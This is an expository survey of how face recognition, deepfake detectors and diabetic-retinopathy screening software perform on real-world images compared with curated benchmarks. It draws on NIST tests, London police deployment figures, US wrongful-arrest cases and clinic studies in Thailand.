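The detector also marks landmarks, typically the eyes, nose and corners of the mouth. Software then shifts, rotates and stretches the picture until the landmarks sit at fixed positions in a small square, 112 pixels wide in *DaliID*. On a blurred face, the detector may misplace the landmarks by several pixels, which shifts every other feature in the aligned picture. On a face in profile, one eye is hidden, and stretching the picture cannot recover it. *50 Years of Automated Face Recognition* (Kim, Jain and Liu, 2025) credits some of the best results on tiny faces to a method that gives the network the landmark positions, which makes it less sensitive to poor alignment.

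The network then converts the square into an embedding, a list of often 512 numbers that works like a direction in space. Training pulls pictures of one person towards the same direction and pushes different people apart. ArcFace, a widely used training method, keeps a reference direction for each person in the training set. It scores a picture against each person by cos θ, where θ is the angle between the picture's embedding and that person's direction. For the correct person, it uses cos(θ + m) instead. If the margin m is 29 degrees, a picture must lie within 41 degrees of the right person's direction to score at least as well as it does for a wrong person 70 degrees away. The margin forces each person's pictures into a tighter cluster.

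None of this helps if the camera did not record facial detail. Kim and colleagues note that IJB-S images often lack it, so models rely instead on cues such as beards and hair colour, which many people share.

The usual similarity score is the cosine of the angle between two embeddings. Poor images tend to lower this score for two pictures of the same person. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2019), which runs the best-known independent tests of face recognition, reported that for at least 5% of images, the right person often ranked first but with a score too low to distinguish from a false match.

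Very poor images can also raise the similarity score for two different people. In *Peepers & Pixels*, Merino, Pangelinan and colleagues (2025) shrank one photo in each pair of mugshots and compared the pairs using an ArcFace network. They set the threshold at 0.356, which should accept only one in 10,000 pairs of different people. The network wrongly accepted two of 32 such pairs when the shrunken face had ten pixels between the pupils, and 21 when it had five. Each resolution was tested on different pairs, all chosen as lookalikes, so a few errors were likely, but the network made no more than two at any of the four higher resolutions.

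Sharpening CCTV faces before recognition helps a little. Das and colleagues' system correctly identified 62.6% of faces without sharpening. The best of four enhancement models raised this to 64.8% without further training, and another reached 70.1% after training on good photographs degraded with software. Training one model on real CCTV images, which had no exactly matching sharp versions, cut accuracy to 3.2%. The gains may be overstated because the training set appears to include other images of the people in the test. Enhancement models also add plausible detail that may not belong to the person in the picture.

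### One-to-one and one-to-many

Verification is a one-to-one comparison, as when a passport gate checks a traveller against the photograph in the passport. Identification is a one-to-many search, which compares one face, the probe, with a gallery of known people. Researchers often test identification with probes of people who are all in the gallery, and report rank-1 accuracy, the share of searches in which the right person comes first. But most people a CCTV camera films are not in any police gallery, as *Surveillance Face Recognition Challenge* (2018) notes. A working system must therefore also be able to report that a face has no match.

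Two further measures cover this case. The false positive identification rate is the share of searches for people outside the gallery that still return a match above the threshold. The true positive identification rate is the share of searches for people in the gallery that return the correct person above the threshold.

A threshold that is safe for one-to-one checks can be useless for a search. If a threshold accepts one in a million pairs of different people, and the comparisons are independent, the chance of at least one false match in a gallery of N people is 1 − (1 − 0.000001)ᴺ. For a gallery of 1.6 million, that is about 80%. Keeping the chance at 0.3% would require a threshold that accepts only about two pairs in a billion, which would miss more genuine matches.

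Police searches of stored images often use no threshold. NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2020) distinguishes "identification", which uses a threshold above zero, from "investigation", which uses a threshold of zero. In investigation mode, the system returns the closest candidates for a person to examine, however weak the matches are. If none of the stored images show the person being searched for, every candidate is wrong.

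### Labeled Faces in the Wild and IJB-S

For years the standard test was Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW), which has 13,233 pictures of 5,749 people, taken from Yahoo! news stories. Despite the name, most are clear photographs of public figures. A system has to classify 6,000 pairs of pictures as showing the same person or different people, and half the pairs are matches. Kim and colleagues list one network that scores 99.83% and another, 60 times smaller, that scores 99.55%. The first makes about 10 mistakes and the second 27, so LFW can barely separate a strong system from a weaker one. Researchers moved on to harder collections, and Kim and colleagues give the best published results on these.

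| Benchmark | Images | Measure | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| CFP-FP | Celebrities, frontal against profile | Pairs judged correctly | 99.3% |
| IJB-C | Varied photographs and video frames | Genuine matches accepted, at a false positive rate of 0.01% | 98.0% |
| TinyFace | Faces averaging 20 × 16 pixels | Rank-1 accuracy | 75.8% |
| IJB-S | Surveillance video against good photographs | Rank-1 accuracy | 73.0% |

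The scores use different measures, so the drop from 98% to 73% does not reflect image quality alone. Still, the CFP-FP result suggests that a turned head is no longer a serious problem when the picture is sharp. The low scores come from collections where the face is also small or blurred.

The IJB-S dataset contains video of 202 people at a US Department of Defense site, filmed by cameras at various heights and distances. Because a gallery of 202 people is small, Kim and colleagues added up to 10,000 other people from another dataset and repeated the searches.

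| Gallery size | Rank-1 accuracy | True positive identification rate, at a false positive rate of 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 202 | 62.0% | 46.1% |
| 1,202 | 56.1% | 43.7% |
| 5,202 | 51.1% | 40.8% |
| 10,202 | 48.4% | 38.0% |

Even with a gallery of 202 people, the system found fewer than half of its targets when it had to keep false alarms to 1%. Rank-1 accuracy fell by about eight points with each tenfold increase in gallery size. *What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images* (2026) reviews earlier work that found the same roughly linear fall against the logarithm of gallery size. As the gallery grows, the true match's score stays the same, but the highest-scoring stranger resembles the probe more closely. Extending the line to a million people would put rank-1 accuracy near 32%, though nobody has tested whether it stays straight that far.

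### NIST's tests by image type

NIST runs companies' algorithms on government photographs that the companies cannot see. NIST (2021) describes three kinds of search. One compares mugshots with a mugshot gallery of up to 12 million people. The other two search a gallery of portraits that closely follow the ISO standard, one using photographs from an airport immigration lane and the other using photographs from a registered-traveller kiosk.

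The Federation of American Scientists, a US policy research group, summarised the results in a 2026 report, *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes*. The figures below are for the best algorithm on each test.

| Comparison | False positive rate | Genuine matches missed |
|---|---|---|
| Two good frontal photographs, January 2025 | 0.003% of pairs | 0.13%, or 1 in 800 |
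| Two mugshots, March 2026 | 1 in a million pairs | 1 in 500 |
| Mugshot against 1.6 million mugshots, 2025 | 0.3% of searches | 0.05%, or 1 in 2,000 |

When the best mugshot algorithm compared kiosk photographs with visa photographs, it missed about one match in 30. The Federation of American Scientists describes this as a fairly typical 18-fold increase from one in 500. That baseline matches the table's figure for one-to-one mugshot comparison, but NIST's test of kiosk photographs against portraits is a one-to-many search. (NIST's one-to-one evaluation also has a kiosk category, but it pairs kiosk with border photographs, according to Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1*.) Against the mugshot search figure of one in 2,000, the increase would be about 67-fold. The kiosk and mugshot tests differ in their gallery photographs as well as their probes, and may differ in their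 false positive rates, so neither multiple isolates the effect of the kiosk camera. Both suggest that the miss rate rose well over tenfold, among travellers who had chosen to use the machine.

The error rate in the immigration lane falls in between, but the exact figure is less clear. Kim and colleagues report a 0.13% miss rate for the best system in visa-to-border searches of a 12.4-million gallery, but they give no false positive rate, and NIST describes its 12-million gallery as containing mugshots. These results also keep changing. In August, the vendor IDEMIA Public Security (2026) announced that it had come first in NIST's latest border search, with significantly improved results.

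### Differences between demographic groups

NIST finds fairly small differences between groups in missed matches but large ones in false matches. For the top algorithm in March 2025, the false match rate was about one in 15,000 for Eastern European men aged 35 to 50 and about one in 50 for West African women over 65, a 358-fold difference according to the Federation of American Scientists. Averaged over the ten best algorithms, the rate was 23 times higher for West Africans than for Eastern Europeans, 4.6 times higher for women than for men, and 2.9 times higher for people over 65 than for those aged 20 to 35. A system that uses the same match threshold for everyone therefore protects some groups much less than others against false matches.

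The most extreme ratios are the least reliable, because they divide one noisy estimate by another. Cameras and labelling errors also vary between countries, and a photograph filed under the wrong name looks like a false match. The chief scientist of one leading company told the Federation that the difference between racial groups in practice is closer to 1.5-fold. That figure is unpublished and comes from someone with an interest in the result, but NIST's figures come from good photographs, so they do not establish the size of the gap on street footage either.

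Unbalanced training data is one likely cause of the differences in accuracy between racial groups. Algorithms developed in Western countries have done better on white faces, and those developed in East Asia have done better on East Asian faces. Using the same number of pictures for each group may not be enough to remove the differences. One dataset did this for four groups, but the Asian and Indian faces were consistently larger in the frame. Some companies have reduced the differences over successive versions of their software, while others have let them grow.

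### Whether test scores carry over to the street

Canmetin, Zaccour and Rocher (2025), in *Why We Shouldn’t Trust Facial Recognition’s Glowing Test Scores*, object to justifying police cameras with figures such as 99.95% accuracy (equivalent to missing one match in 2,000). They argue that the test images are too clean, since even the less controlled ones in NIST's evaluation come from service-desk webcams, not rainy streets or crowds. They also say that test galleries are too small to represent searches of hundreds of millions of faces, and that the people in them do not represent the people the cameras will scan.

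One reply is that a benchmark can rank algorithms correctly even if its error rates are too low. Borsukiewicz, Lunghi and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Face Recognition without Real Faces*, ran 24 models on established benchmarks and found that the benchmarks of real faces ranked the models in largely the same order. This resembles the straight lines that Miller and colleagues found for object recognition. However, three of the real-face benchmarks share many of their photographs, and none consists of surveillance video.

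Kim and colleagues' results show that ranking networks by their IJB-C scores can miss differences in how well they perform on surveillance video. Two networks with the same design and training method, but different training data, score 97.10% and 97.14% on IJB-C. On IJB-S, which uses surveillance video, they score 65.95% and 71.90%. A buyer who compared them only on IJB-C would see no reason to prefer the second network, even though it scores about six points higher on IJB-S.

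The critique is also weaker for phones and passport gates, because people there face the camera and want the system to work, much as in the tests. The Federation of American Scientists accepts that modern systems can be highly accurate in such conditions. NIST has also done some testing on uncooperative subjects. Its 2017 *Face In Video Evaluation (FIVE)* tested algorithms on people who were mostly unaware of the cameras, in settings such as a sports arena and a passenger concourse. Those results are now too old to describe current systems, so the critics still have reason to demand new tests in operational conditions.

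### Police cameras in London

London's Metropolitan Police has used live facial recognition long enough to produce operational figures. Cameras scan passers-by, software compares them with a watchlist, and officers decide whether to stop anyone it flags. Canmetin and colleagues cite an independent review of the early trials, in which only eight of 42 matches (19%) could be confirmed as correct. The other 34 were not all proven errors, but a system that officers can trust should have a much higher share of confirmed matches.

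The National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute, later tested police systems in live settings. Such tests can include volunteers whose faces are on the watchlist, so testers can count misses as well as false alerts. Canmetin and colleagues say the laboratory's sample had too few people aged 12 to 18 and none under 12, although police cameras scan children too. British Transport Police chose NeoFace, an algorithm the laboratory had tested, for a trial at London stations in 2026, according to City AM's *Facial recognition trial at London Bridge flags children in early tests*.

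Recent false alert counts are very low.

| Deployment | Faces scanned | False alerts | Arrests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Met, year to September 2025 | Over 3 million | 10 | |
| Met, 2025 | About 4 million | | 801 |
| Met fixed cameras, Croydon, six months | Over 470,000 | | 173 |
| British Transport Police, 2026 | Over 500,000 | 1 | 0 |

The first row comes from The Straits Times' *On London's streets, facial recognition tests the balance between security and liberty*, the second from City AM, the third from SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026) and the last from Carter's *Fraser Sampson questions British Transport Police Facial Recognition In London trial* (2026). The counts come from the police, and reports of them vary. Biometric Update's *London police says facial recognition contributed to murder rate drop* reports eight false identifications, four of which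 led to a police check, among about three million passers-by.

Ten false alerts in three million is a rate of one in 300,000. The true rate at the stations is much less certain, because one false alert in 500,000 faces is statistically compatible with a rate as high as one in 90,000. Ten errors are far too few to compare demographic groups.

The operational figures don't include people on the watchlist who walked past without triggering an alert. At the Met's 2025 rate of about 20 arrests per 100,000 faces, the station trial would have produced about 100 arrests, but it produced none. The counts of alerts and arrests are not enough to determine whether the watchlist was narrower, wanted people avoid stations, or the system failed to flag them.

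The Met's system succeeds partly because one of the two images in each comparison is curated. Its watchlist has about 17,000 people and consists mainly of custody photographs. CCTV images are not accurate enough to be included, according to the Straits Times. The system's success also depends on the match threshold. The table below assumes that 100,000 people walk past a camera and 30 of them are on the watchlist. The first column uses the false positive rate from NIST's mugshot search, 0.3%, and the second uses the Met's rate of one in 300,000. The shares of wanted people found are invented, with a lower share at the stricter threshold.

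| | 0.3% | 1 in 300,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Wanted people flagged | 27 of 30 (90%) | 18 of 30 (60%) |
| Wanted people missed | 3 | 12 |
| False alerts | 300 | 0.33 |
| Share of alerts that are correct | 8% | 98% |

Even a false positive rate of 0.3% would produce about 300 false alerts in this crowd, because 99,970 people in it are not on the list. Officers would stop about 11 of these people for every person on the list. At the stricter setting, the system would produce about one false alert across three crowds of this size, but it would miss 12 of the 30 wanted people in each.

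Even when false matches are rare, officers stop some people by mistake. In 2024, police near London Bridge stopped Shaun Thompson, a community worker, for about 30 minutes after a false match. He and the campaign group Big Brother Watch challenged the Met's use of the technology in court and lost in April 2026. The Met says no false alert has led to an arrest.

### Wrongful arrests in the United States

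Most of the documented American cases come from searches of stored footage. In these searches, the gallery can be thousands of times larger than the Met's watchlist, and the software returns a list of candidates. The Federation of American Scientists counted at least nine wrongful arrests by March 2026, mostly of Black people. *Are you In or Out (of gallery)?* (2025) links such arrests to searches in which the real culprit is not in the gallery, so the top candidate is someone else.

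Robert Williams's case, which Merino and colleagues reconstruct from court documents, shows how several errors combined. After a theft in Detroit, an analyst took three stills from a surveillance video, judged them to be of poor quality, and submitted one anyway. Two algorithms searched about 49 million driving licence, state ID and arrest photographs, and each returned 243 candidates. An expired licence photograph of Williams came ninth on one list. His current licence photograph was also in the gallery but appeared on neither list, which should have raised doubts. The analyst still chose him, citing several features that looked consistent, and Detroit police later arrested him.

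The image was bad and the software's ranking was weak, but people decided to run the search, pick the ninth candidate and make the arrest. Human responsibility is even clearer in other cases. Police held Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, for 11 hours over a carjacking, although footage showed the suspect was not pregnant. Christopher Gatlin spent 17 months in jail after a search with a grainy picture of a hooded, partly hidden face, which no system could be expected to identify reliably. Police had no corroborating evidence against him.

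Human reviewers do not reliably correct bad matches. Merino and colleagues also gave their mugshot pairs to 100 untrained people, who had up to 15 seconds to judge each pair.

| Pixels between the pupils | People correct | People's average certainty | ArcFace correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 66.2% | 79.3% | 96.9% |
| 20 | 63.5% | 78.5% | 98.4% |
| 15 | 58.3% | 78.0% | 100% |
| 10 | 50.7% | 77.0% | 95.3% |
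| 5 | 35.9% | 70.7% | 26.6% |

People's accuracy nearly halved, while their certainty barely changed. Accuracy could fall below 50% because "unsure" apparently counted as wrong. Down to ten pixels, the software was far better than the people who would be checking it, but at five pixels neither was useful. The software's good results at low resolution come from shrunken mugshots with even lighting and a frontal pose, so they are weak evidence of how it would perform on a real CCTV still with the same number of pixels. Trained examiners may do better than these volunteers, but not on the worst images. In an earlier study that Merino and colleagues review, forensic experts' accuracy fell from 94–99% on the best surveillance pictures to 45–54% on the worst.

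If police show a witness the software's candidate, the witness cannot independently confirm the match either. The search returned that person from among millions because they look like the suspect, so a witness who sees the resemblance adds little. The Federation of American Scientists notes that some officers also made suggestive remarks. The US Department of Justice advises police to treat search results only as an investigative lead, never as the sole basis for identification. Following that advice means looking for evidence that does not depend on the face, such as an alibi or phone records.

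## Deepfake detectors: from research datasets to images circulating online

A deepfake is an image, video or recording in which AI has created or altered a person's likeness. Deepfake detectors are classifiers that score how likely an image or video is to be fake. Many of them first crop and align a face, as face recognition systems do, but then check it for signs of manipulation instead of identifying the person. Their AUROC is often above 0.95 on research datasets, but several well-known detectors do little better than guessing on material collected from social media.

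### What a detector learns from its training data

In *Performance Decay in Deepfake Detection*, Richings, Leblanc and colleagues (2025) trained a detector in a fairly typical way on version 1.1 of DeepSpeak, a dataset of people talking to webcams. The training set has about 5,250 real videos and 5,300 fakes from a handful of face-swapping and lip-syncing programs. The team cropped the face from up to 50 frames of each video and labelled each crop real or fake to match its video. A network pretrained on ImageNet was trained to classify the crops, and a second network combined its output across frames. Nobody appeared in both the training and test videos, so the detector could not do well by memorising faces. Its AUROC on the test videos was 0.997.

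This procedure doesn't specify which differences the network should use. Early deepfakes had visible flaws, such as seams around the pasted face, warped features and unnatural blinking. Newer ones leave subtler traces. For example, many generators enlarge a small internal image into the final picture, which can leave regular patterns in the fine detail. *VendorBench-100* (Deshmukh, Rashidunnabi and colleagues, 2026) notes that face-swapping programs, older generators called GANs and diffusion models, which are now dominant, each leave a different statistical fingerprint. A detector that has learned to recognize one of these fingerprints may miss the others.

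Real and fake images in a dataset can differ in ways unrelated to forgery. If the real images are compressed JPEG files and the fakes are not, a network can separate them by compression alone. Miyachi and Uys (2026) say in *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* that differences in compression and resolution confounded results on GenImage, a popular collection of generated images. The compression shortcut fails on social media, where sites compress real and fake images alike.

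Real images online also differ from those in research datasets. *Fit for Purpose?* (Lin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compared the frequency spectra of the two groups, which show how much of a picture is coarse structure and how much is fine detail. The research images included sharp portraits 1,024 pixels wide and photographs of celebrities, while the real political images from social media were mostly small and heavily compressed. The fakes online also differed from those in the research datasets. On 232 political images, the best academic or government detector had an AUROC of about 0.75.

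### Deepfake-Eval-2024

*Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra, Lee and colleagues, 2025) is the most widely cited test of detectors on media circulating online. Most of the material came from users of TrueMedia.org, a free non-profit service where journalists, fact-checkers and later the public could submit suspicious media. The team added posts that X users had flagged as possibly manipulated. After removing duplicates and any images or videos without a photorealistic face, they had 1,975 images, 45 hours of video and 56.5 hours of audio. The material came from 88 websites and included 52 languages.

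Seven people labelled the collection by tracing original sources, consulting fact-checkers and looking for signs of AI, such as merged fingers. They excluded anything they could not classify. People mostly submitted media they found hard to judge, so the collection probably has a higher share of difficult cases than an ordinary social media feed.

Chandra and colleagues tested three open-source detectors for each type of media. They then fine-tuned the detectors (continued their training) on 60% of the new material and tested them on the rest. The table gives AUROC for images and video.

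| Detector | Media | Original test data | Deepfake-Eval-2024 | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenConViT | Video | 0.96 | 0.63 | 0.82 |
| FTCN | Video | 0.87 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| Styleflow | Video | 0.95 | 0.51 | 0.56 |
| UFD | Image | 0.94 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| DistilDIRE | Image | 0.99 | 0.52 | 0.56 |
| NPR | Image | 0.98 | 0.53 | 0.73 or 0.55 |

(The paper's main text and supplement disagree about NPR.)

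The paper reports that AUROC fell by an average of 50% for video detectors and 45% for image detectors, relative to their original scores, although the video scores in its table give an average fall of only 41%. These percentages understate the loss because a detector that guesses still scores 0.5. The image detectors' average fell from 0.97 to 0.54, so they lost more than 90% of their advantage over guessing.

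Two of the off-the-shelf video detectors were 21% less accurate on videos that appeared to come from diffusion models. Fine-tuning reduced this gap to about 5%, which suggests that the detectors had not seen enough such videos. Fine-tuning helped less with videos that mixed real and fake faces. Detectors built to judge faces are unlikely to notice changes outside the face, such as altered objects, and for these changes the gap grew from 17% to 35% after fine-tuning.

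Commercial detectors did better. The best for video had an accuracy of 78% and an AUROC of 0.79, and the best for images had 82% and 0.90. The supplement lists another image detector with a higher accuracy, 86%, but a slightly lower AUROC. None reached 90% accuracy, the researchers' minimum estimate for human analysts. The researchers based that estimate on how often two labellers agreed, and the labellers could look up where an image came from, whereas the detectors had only the file.

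### A simple detector reaches 81%

*Revisiting Simple Baselines for In-The-Wild Deepfake Detection* (Castaneda, So-Tang and Gurung, September 2025) showed that an old design for open-source detectors could do much better on images than the earlier fine-tuning results suggested. It used the approach behind UFD, which puts a simple classifier on top of a general-purpose vision network. Chandra and colleagues had reported 63% accuracy for UFD after fine-tuning, but UFD achieved this by labelling every image fake, which takes no skill because about 61% of the images are fake.

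Castaneda and colleagues used the same split of the data and tried different networks, learning rates (how much each training step changes the network) and schedules for lowering the rate. With one network, ConvNeXt, accuracy on the images used for tuning ranged from 61% to 85% depending on the learning rate and schedule. On the 789 test images, their two best detectors reached 81%, almost matching the 82% of the best commercial detector in the main results.

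In addition to better tuning, Castaneda and colleagues trained the whole network, whereas the original UFD method trains only the classifier on top of a frozen general-purpose network. They found that freezing the network gave worse results.

This result rules out the most pessimistic explanation of the gap, that fakes in circulation no longer carry usable traces. It also weakens the case for a new network design, since standard networks did well after training on only about 1,000 suitable images. The most likely cause of the gap is therefore the training data. But the training and test images came from the same year and sources, so the detector may have learned features specific to that collection as well as signs of forgery. The 81% shows what retraining on local examples can recover, but it is weak evidence of accuracy on next year's fakes.

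### How much of a benchmark needs forensic skill?

Pagon, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Deepfake Benchmarks Measure?*, audited the benchmarks using networks that had been trained on large amounts of unlabelled images or video and then frozen, or left unchanged. They ran each benchmark's files through a network, averaged its internal activity into one list of numbers per file, and trained a linear classifier on those lists to tell real files from fake ones. Such a classifier can only compute a weighted sum of the numbers, so if it does well, the general-purpose network already separates most of the real and fake files.

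On AIGVDBench, a set of generated videos, the linear classifier had an average AUROC of 0.885, compared with 0.898 for the best specialised detector. The linear classifier had trained on fakes from just one of the 31 generators. On Celeb-DF++, a set of face deepfakes, it scored 0.797. The best specialised detector scored 0.830, but the other seven scored between 0.675 and 0.723. These comparisons slightly favour the linear classifier, because the paper reports results from the network layer that worked best on the test data. On Celeb-DF++, one of the other layers scored 0.48.

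Pagon and colleagues conclude that a high score on these benchmarks is weak evidence of forensic understanding. UFD, which is also a simple classifier on a frozen network, had an AUROC of 0.94 on research data but 0.56 on Deepfake-Eval-2024. These results suggest that even if a general-purpose network picks up genuine traces of forgery without being trained to, this is not enough in practice.

The audit also offers an explanation for why some generators are harder to detect than others. For each generator, the researchers calculated

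Δ = (distance to the real training files) − (distance to the nearest group of fake training files)

The distance compares the average and spread of the frozen network's features for two groups of files. Generators with a high Δ, whose output resembled the training fakes more than the real files, were generally easier to detect. On the video benchmark, the rank correlation between Δ and AUROC reached 0.94 at the best layer, though it was weaker for faces. A benchmark with dozens of generators can therefore still test little that is new if most of them resemble those in the training set.

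### Shared, printed and photographed images

Even a fake from a familiar generator changes as people share it. Li, Wang and colleagues measured this with 10,000 real and 10,000 generated images in *Bridging the Gap Between Ideal and Real-world Evaluation*, presented at the ICCV computer vision conference in 2025. They sent every image through services such as WhatsApp, Telegram and X two to six times. They also made "re-digitised" copies by scanning or photographing a printout, or by photographing a screen or projection. Each copy kept its original's label, real or generated.

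The study tested 17 detectors, nearly all fine-tuned on part of the dataset, along with ten general-purpose multimodal models. It also tested 192 people, half on everyday scenes and half on subjects such as war, disasters and politics. Each cell below gives the share of fakes, then of real images, that the detector or group classified correctly.

| | Original | After sharing | Re-digitised |
|---|---|---|---|
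| DRCT-ConvB | 94% / 96% | 93% / 95% | 64% / 96% |
| AIDE | 79% / 79% | 75% / 79% | 76% / 83% |
| DIRE | 90% / 98% | 90% / 98% | 1% / 99% |
| SAFE | 98% / 88% | 1% / 99% | 2% / 99% |
| GPT-4o | 96% / 93% | 79% / 90% | 69% / 77% |
| People, everyday scenes | 65% / 82% | 47% / 72% | 42% / 84% |
| People, news subjects | 46% / 84% | 23% / 79% | 29% / 65% |

SAFE was the best at detecting fakes in the original files, but after ordinary sharing it labeled almost everything real. A buyer who saw only the original-file results would probably choose it. DRCT-ConvB and DIRE, which both use a diffusion model to reconstruct images, were almost unaffected by sharing. AIDE, which combines several kinds of evidence, including the content of the scene, was less accurate on the original files but changed little under either treatment. Because the study used fixed yes-or-no decisions, it does not show whether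 sharing removed the evidence SAFE relies on or only moved its scores below the threshold, as in the earlier example of a clinic's new camera.

People did worse than the best detectors throughout, although most of the detectors, unlike the people, had trained on similar images. Participants took a second test after seeing a few examples, and the share of fakes they caught rose from 42% to 56%. Their accuracy on real images also rose, from 78% to 82%, so they were not simply calling more images fake. No one took the second test without seeing the examples, so some of the improvement may have come from practice.

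### Commercial detectors in 2026

In July 2026, Deshmukh and colleagues compared five named commercial detectors with seven multimodal models and 24 open-source detectors. They tested them on 79 fake and 21 real images, chosen to be difficult. Most of the images were small, and some were real photographs in which a phone's AI tools had altered one area. The table shows all five commercial products and the models with the highest AUROC in the other two groups.

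| Detector | AUROC | Fakes caught | Real images cleared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Defend | 0.98 | 99% | 86% |
| TruthScan | 0.92 | 35% | 100% |
| Hive | 0.90 | 30% | 100% |
| Reality Defender | 0.89 | 84% | 90% |
| Sightengine | 0.70 | 25% | 100% |
| DRCT (open-source) | 0.87 | 35% | 90% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (multimodal) | 0.79 | 35% | 100% |

Hive and Reality Defender rank the images about equally well, but at a threshold of 0.5, Hive misses 70% of the fakes and Reality Defender misses 16%. The test has only 21 real images, so even a detector that scores 100% in the last column could still have a false alarm rate as high as 13%. One open-source detector was 81% accurate but labeled 19 of the 21 real photographs fake.

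Miyachi and Uys work for BitMind, which sells the detector their paper tests. The detector was not trained on Deepfake-Eval-2024, and its AUROC on that benchmark was 0.915 for images and 0.822 for video. This is further evidence that broad, recent training data can close much of the gap, though the detector was released in April 2026 and had the advantage of being tested on older fakes, from 2024.

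They also report that the product catches 58% of fake images and 24% of fake videos at a threshold that wrongly flags only 1% of real files. If only 1% of a site's images were fake, most of the image detector's alarms would still be false, as with the looser threshold in the police camera example.

### When the class "fake" changes

A new camera changes only how pictures look, whereas a new generator changes what one of the two classes consists of. The images that a detector should call fake are a mixture:

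P(X | fake) = w₁P₁(X) + w₂P₂(X) + … + wₙPₙ(X)

Here Pₖ(X) describes the images that generator k produces, and wₖ is its share of all fakes. If only the shares change, developers can give some training images more weight. A generator released after training had a share of zero in the training set, so there are no images from it to reweight. Its makers also usually try to make its output look more like real photographs.

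Richings and colleagues isolated this effect fairly well by testing their detector on DeepSpeak 2.0, which also shows people at webcams but uses newer deepfake programs. The detector still recognised 96% of real videos, down from 97%, but it caught only 64% of fakes, down from 99%. A detector trained on version 2.0 recognised only 76% of the real videos in version 1.1, which shows that the real videos had changed somewhat too.

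A generator's release date matters less than how much the generator differs from those in the detector's training set. *The Calibrated Deepfake Trust Score (CDTS)* (2026) examined a detector's calibration on 21 generators from 2016 to 2024. Newer generators tended to be harder for the detector, but release date had no significant effect on calibration once the study accounted for how well the detector recognised each generator's fakes. With only 21 generators, the study could have missed a modest effect.

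Estimates of how quickly a detector goes out of date vary widely. *Revisiting Deepfake Detection* (2025) tried 618 combinations of training methods and settings, and even the best fell to random guessing within three steps along its sequence of generators. BitMind's November 2025 detector did much better, scoring an AUROC of 0.842 on images from generators it hadn't been trained on. The April 2026 version, which was trained on output from those generators, scored 0.902. It also caught 92% of fake images and 80% of fake videos that participants in BitMind's own competition produced more than two months after its release. That test included no real files, so it can't measure false alarms.

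Retraining also requires deciding what counts as fake. Chandra and colleagues labelled an image fake if AI had altered any part of it, but counted a real photograph with a sticker or caption as real. Castaneda and colleagues found images labelled fake that seemed to come from ordinary editing software. As more phones offer AI editing, a holiday photograph with one object removed could be labelled differently in different datasets, and improving the detector would not settle which label is right.

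## Eye screening for diabetes: from curated retinal photographs to clinics

Diabetes can damage the small blood vessels of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. This damage, called diabetic retinopathy, can become dangerous without causing symptoms, but early treatment can preserve sight. Health services therefore regularly photograph the retinas of people with diabetes, and software can grade the photographs. The main difficulty in clinics is that many photographs are too dark, blurred or obstructed to grade.

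### A standard photograph and an agreed scale

A fundus camera photographs the retina through the pupil. With a table-top model, the patient's chin sits on a rest that keeps the eye at a set distance from the lens. The operator usually centres a 45-degree view on the macula, the area that provides sharp central vision. Staff may first widen the pupil with eye drops to let in more light. Retinas also have much the same layout in everyone, so these pictures vary far less than photographs of kitchens or street scenes.

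The labels are standardised too. Most studies grade retinopathy on an international five-level scale: none, mild, moderate, severe and proliferative, in which abnormal new blood vessels grow. Screening programmes usually turn the grades into a yes-or-no decision. Patients with moderate or worse retinopathy, or signs of swelling in the macula (macular oedema), have "referable" disease and should see an eye specialist.

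In *Development and Validation of a Deep Learning Algorithm* (2016), Gulshan, Peng and colleagues, mostly at Google, trained and tested a neural network on curated retinal photographs. The 128,175 training images came from a US screening network and three Indian eye hospitals, and ophthalmologists and senior trainees graded each one three to seven times. The test images came from later patients of the US network and from three French hospitals, and at least seven ophthalmologists graded each one.

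The network's AUROC was 0.991 on the US images and 0.990 on the French ones. At an operating point chosen for high sensitivity, it found 97.5% of referable cases in the US set and 96.1% in the French set, with a specificity of 93–94% in both. It therefore performed almost as well on the images from French hospitals. But these scores cover only photographs that the ophthalmologists considered fully gradable, which were 88.4% of the US images and 99.8% of the French ones.

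### Thailand's screening programme

Thailand has about 4.5 million people with diabetes and only 200 retinal specialists, so nurses and technicians do some of the grading. Ruamviboonsuk, Krause and colleagues tested a later version of Google's software on 25,326 gradable images from all 13 of the country's health regions, taken with cameras from six manufacturers (*Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity*, 2019). The software's sensitivity for moderate or worse retinopathy was 97%, compared with 74% for the programme's own graders, and its specificity was 96%, compared with 98%. Of 398 images with proliferative disease, the human graders would have failed to refer 56 and the software 18.

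Two choices made these results look better than they would have been in practice. The first was to accept most of the answers on which the software and the human grader agreed about referable disease, although both could be wrong. Retinal specialists reviewed the images on which the two disagreed, but only a 5% sample of those on which they agreed, and confirmed 96.2% of the answers in that sample. Applying that rate to the unchecked images lowers the software's sensitivity to 86% and the graders' to 61%. A small error rate has a large effect because about 22,000 of the images were in the healthy group. If 1% of those actually showed referable disease, that would add about 220 missed cases.

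The second choice was to exclude 4,595 images, about 15% of the original set, because the grader or the software marked them ungradable. Ruamviboonsuk and colleagues acknowledge that this may have inflated the software's performance. A working programme would still have to find out whether these patients had disease, but nobody examined them in another way for the study, so the number who did is unknown.

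In *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) studied the introduction of Google's software in eleven Thai clinics by observing and interviewing nurses. Previously, nurses had assessed each photograph themselves, with varying skill, and then sent it to an ophthalmologist. The software was meant to give a result during the visit, but it rejected more than a fifth of the photographs because they fell below its quality threshold.

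Poor lighting was one cause. Pupils shrink in a bright room, so less light reaches the retina and the photograph comes out dark. Slow internet connections also delayed results, because the clinics had to upload the images. Patients whose photographs failed the check faced the time and expense of another trip to see a specialist. Beede and colleagues did not measure diagnostic accuracy, and their findings concern patients whom the earlier calculation left out, so the findings do not contradict the 97% sensitivity.

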